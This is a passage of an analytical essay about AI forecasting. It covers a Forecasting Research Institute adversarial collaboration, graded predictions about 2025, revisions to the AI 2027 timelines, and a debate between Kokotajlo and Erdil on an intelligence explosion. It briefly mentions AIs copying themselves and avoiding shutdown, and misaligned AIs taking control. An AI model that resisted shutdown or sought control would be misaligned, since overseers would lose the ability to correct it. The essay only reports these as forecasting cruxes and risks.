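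They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or something comparably bad) by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.1%. By the end the figures were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants said their changes weren't due to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so they hadn't simply misunderstood one another.

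The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds about AI risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, learning the answer should narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair's forecasts by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%.

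That seems very little for one of the best questions that 22 people could find in eight weeks. An invented example shows how it can happen. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 20% and the chance that dangerous abilities will appear at 80%. She might raise her risk estimate to 21% if they appear and lower it to 16% if they don't. A skeptic at 0.12% might go up to 0.5% if they appear. The gap between them then grows slightly if the abilities appear, as she expects, and shrinks by about four points only if they don't. The institute adds that if a single question could settle a dispute this large, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

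Participants didn't find progress in many AI abilities, or AI's near-term economic effects, to be strong cruxes. Most of the bets between insiders and skeptics are about those things. The study was about catastrophe, so it doesn't show that such bets are useless for estimating when AGI will arrive. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (90% for the skeptics, 88% for the worried participants). But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450.

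One of the strongest cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about the risk. This may reflect the peer influence that critics suspect in the Bay Area, or only a sensible respect for what informed colleagues have learned.

A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that if a long argument fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. He added that people working on AI safety have more reason to be biased, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. His point about motives is fair, but the superforecasters' record on AI turned out worse than the experts', which is a reason to defer to them less on AI than on other subjects.

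The institute has since set up a panel of experts who regularly forecast AI. In a forecast that Taylor collected in 2025, the panel expected AI's share of American electricity use to rise from 1% to 7% by 2030, and the share of working hours that involve AI assistance to rise from 2% to 18%. Both are large changes, but either could happen without anything most people would call AGI.

### Failed claims about 2025

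The tournament's participants underestimated AI, while people who made bold claims on social media overestimated it. Of the 12 predictions about 2025 that Taylor graded on LessWrong, nine overestimated AI, some only slightly. One was partly right, and Marcus's prediction about his list of tasks was correct. Taylor's own prediction, about a word puzzle, was the only one that underestimated AI.

The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as a program that could prove theorems as well as he could in a proof assistant such as Lean. Taylor marked the prediction false. During 2025 Taelin also predicted that AGI would "more likely than not" come in 2026. Another user expected an AI agent called Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement.

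Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor judged that false "in the relevant sense," because the number of lines is a poor measure of the work. The forecast was too early even by that measure. In mid-2026 Anthropic, which is probably among the heaviest users of its own model, reported that Claude was writing 80% of the code the company merged.

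A forecast scored as false can still have been close. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carried a $1 million reward, in 2025. None did, but Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the seven, less than 11 months after his deadline. McLau was wrong about the company and the year, but he would still have been a better guide to 2026 than most of the people who laughed at him.

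Forecasters have not erred consistently in one direction on benchmarks or on broader claims. Those in the tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks, and those who wrongly predicted AGI overestimated progress on a broader claim. Cotra's 2025 forecasts had the opposite errors, since she was too high on benchmarks and too low on revenue, which is about as broad a measure of usefulness as anyone has. Another user on Taylor's list also guessed too high on a benchmark, predicting a score of 75% on the difficult Humanity's Last Exam, where the best model got 37.2%.

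A simpler explanation is that different people made the two kinds of forecast. The tournament recruited people and asked them all the same questions. Taylor collected notable predictions, and warned that people who make such predictions about the near future are more likely to expect something impressive. Someone who thought 2025 would be uneventful had little reason to post about it. The failed predictions on the list are a good reason not to trust the people who made them, but they are only weak evidence about informed opinion in general.

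### Kokotajlo's moving dates

The best-known dated forecast of recent years is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Alexander helped write it, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes the plot. In the scenario, AI agents gradually improve in 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research itself. AI passes human level around mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Most of the economy is automated by about 2029.

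Events so far are a weak test of the scenario, because many people who reject its ending also expected agents to improve in 2025 and 2026. In a prediction on Taylor's list, Barnett expected *AI 2027* to look roughly correct "based on vibes until around 2029," but he did not expect American economic growth to exceed 15% in any year through 2029, or half of the labor force to leave work. If he is right, the scenario will look accurate for years before its most important predictions fail.

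The authors' own revisions are more informative. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, originally had a median of 2027 for an AI that could take over coding. Around the end of 2025 he moved it to 2029, according to a comment that appears to be his on the AI Futures Project's blog. A few months later the AI Futures Project (2026) reported that his median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new METR results. The milestone was when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In November 2026 he said that full automation of AI research, which is harder, was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. The first and last of these forecasts both point to 2027, so comparing only those two would hide the revisions in between.

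Other forecasters, including Cotra, moved in the same direction in early 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, though it described these guesses as unstable. The forecasters had all seen the same new coding agents, so they had a good reason to move together. But the mood had changed more than the technology. Wiblin recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and a "powerful alien tool" two months later. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, had been rising at a steady, fast rate since September 2024, so someone who followed it instead of the mood would have had less to revise.

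### Over 50% against about 20%

On 27 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a discussion of Kokotajlo's forecast between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Erdil co-founded Mechanize with Barnett and Besiroglu and now works at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) writes that they mainly disagreed about the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel gives Kokotajlo's estimate as above 50% and Erdil's as around 20%, though Erdil said 10% to 20% in the conversation.

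They disagreed mainly about whether AI can speed up its own development without more chips. In the scenario Kokotajlo finds likely, better AIs find ways to get more out of the same computers, which produces still better AIs, until the field has made perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks this could happen, but doesn't think the evidence is strong enough to call it likely so soon. His median forecast for full automation is 2040.

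Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed on. Both thought that even a 20% chance was high enough for society to need a serious plan. Their forecasts still differ enough to help an onlooker decide which man to trust. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the explosion happens by the end of 2028, and Erdil gave 20%. If it happens by then, someone who trusts them equally today would favor Kokotajlo by 2.5 to 1 (50% against 20%). If it doesn't, the same person would favor Erdil by 1.6 to 1 (80% against 50%), or about 62% to 38%.

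A bet at odds between their two figures would look profitable to both, but Kokotajlo might have little use for the winnings, because he expects that misaligned AIs will probably be in control within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. Their forecasts for 2027 will give an earlier indication of who is right. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, while Erdil expects AIs that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
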